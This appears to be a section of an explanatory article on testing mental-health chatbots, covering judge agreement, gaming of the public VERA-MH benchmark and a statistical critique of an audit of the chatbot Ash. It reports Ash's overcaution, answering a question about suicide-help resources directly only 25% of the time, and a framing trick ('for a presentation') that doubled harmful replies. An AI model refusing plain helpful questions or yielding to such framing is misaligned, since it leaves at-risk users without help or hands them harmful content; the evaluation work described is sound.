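In the third version, the team repeated only examples of the rarer kinds of failure. Agreement (intraclass correlation) rose from 0.14 to 0.33 on advice and from 0.55 to 0.74 on boundaries, and stayed at 0.82 on crises. The final judge was still slightly worse than the original model on advice and boundaries. A team that had tracked only the share of failing replies that the judge found would have released the first version, which almost never reported a crisis correctly.

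### When a benchmark stops being useful

Developers can raise a score on a known benchmark without making the chatbot safer. VERA-MH's code, personas and questions are public so that others can check and improve them. Each run produces new conversations, which prevents a model from memorising the answers. But a developer can still tune the model to the 100 personas and the judge's questions.

For example, VERA-MH's rubric penalises a chatbot that fails to ask about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. A developer could respond by training the model to ask in every sad conversation. The rubric also penalises needless questions, but only ten of the personas are not at risk, which gives 20 conversations in a recommended run. Even with no false alarms in those 20, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14%.

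A private test written by different clinicians is the best protection against tuning to the public benchmark. If a new version gains ten points on the public benchmark but only two on the private test, most of the gain probably comes from such tuning. Like any held-out set, the private test becomes less reliable with repeated use, so the developer has to keep commissioning new cases.

Other benchmarks become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, on Ash and six general models, and all seven responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time. GPT-4 had scored 89% in earlier work. The test can no longer rank models, but it is still worth running after each update because a fall to 95% would be an obvious warning.

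### Checking real conversations

Test sets contain only the kinds of cases someone thought to write. In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues looked for failures among real users and reported a false-negative rate of 0.38%. By contrast, an LLM judge rated as harmful 6.2% of Ash's replies to 30 published test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The share rose to 12.3% when the user added that the information was for a presentation.

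The two rates measure different failures, so the gap between them is not evidence that Ash is 16 times safer in real use. The prompts were meant to elicit harmful content, while the audit counted conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. DistressBench shows that a reply can name a helpline and still be poor in other ways.

The audit covered 20,000 conversations in two batches. An LLM judge read each conversation four times, and two psychologists reviewed those the judge flagged but Ash's safety classifier missed.

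| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The 0.38% is the three failures divided by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Three is a minimum, because psychologists in this part of the audit did not see conversations that the judge missed. Dividing by 800 also understates the failure rate among people at risk, since the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations. The paper's own methods section defines the main measure as a share of confirmed cases.

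A better estimate comes from the random sample of 600 conversations, six of which involved risk. That proportion suggests about 200 risky conversations in the full 20,000. Three failures among 200 would be a failure rate of 1.5%, four times the published figure. The estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the number of risky conversations runs from about 75 to 430, which gives a failure rate between 0.7% and 4%. Any failures the judge missed would raise the rate further.

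Ash provided crisis resources in all six of the risky conversations in the random sample. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to the whole sample and conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But if only 1% of conversations involve risk, a rate of 0.5% would mean failing half of the people who need help. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in risky conversations. To lower that limit to 1%, psychologists would need about 300 risky conversations, and if 1% of conversations involve risk, they would have to read about 30,000 at random to find that many.

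All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and Ash didn't simply ignore a plain request for help in any of them. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, it calmed the user without offering resources, though it had offered them a week earlier and did so again three days later.

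The fall from three failures to none is not evidence that Ash improved, because if the true rate had stayed the same, there would be a one-in-four chance that all three failures fell in the same batch. The stricter threshold in December did not hide failures like September's, since the judge had flagged all three of those in at least three readings.

Slingshot AI employs four of the paper's six authors and helped fund the research of a fifth. The users had all agreed to share their data for research, and people who don't agree may talk about risk differently. The audit also didn't measure overcaution. In a separate test, when asked about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, while the other models did so 74% to 100% of the time.

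The audit's most useful finding for the next cycle may be the user's private code of shapes and colours, which a benchmark author would be unlikely to invent. Clinicians can write new conversations in which users explain other private codes and return to them later. This protects the original user's privacy and tests whether a repair works for other codes too.
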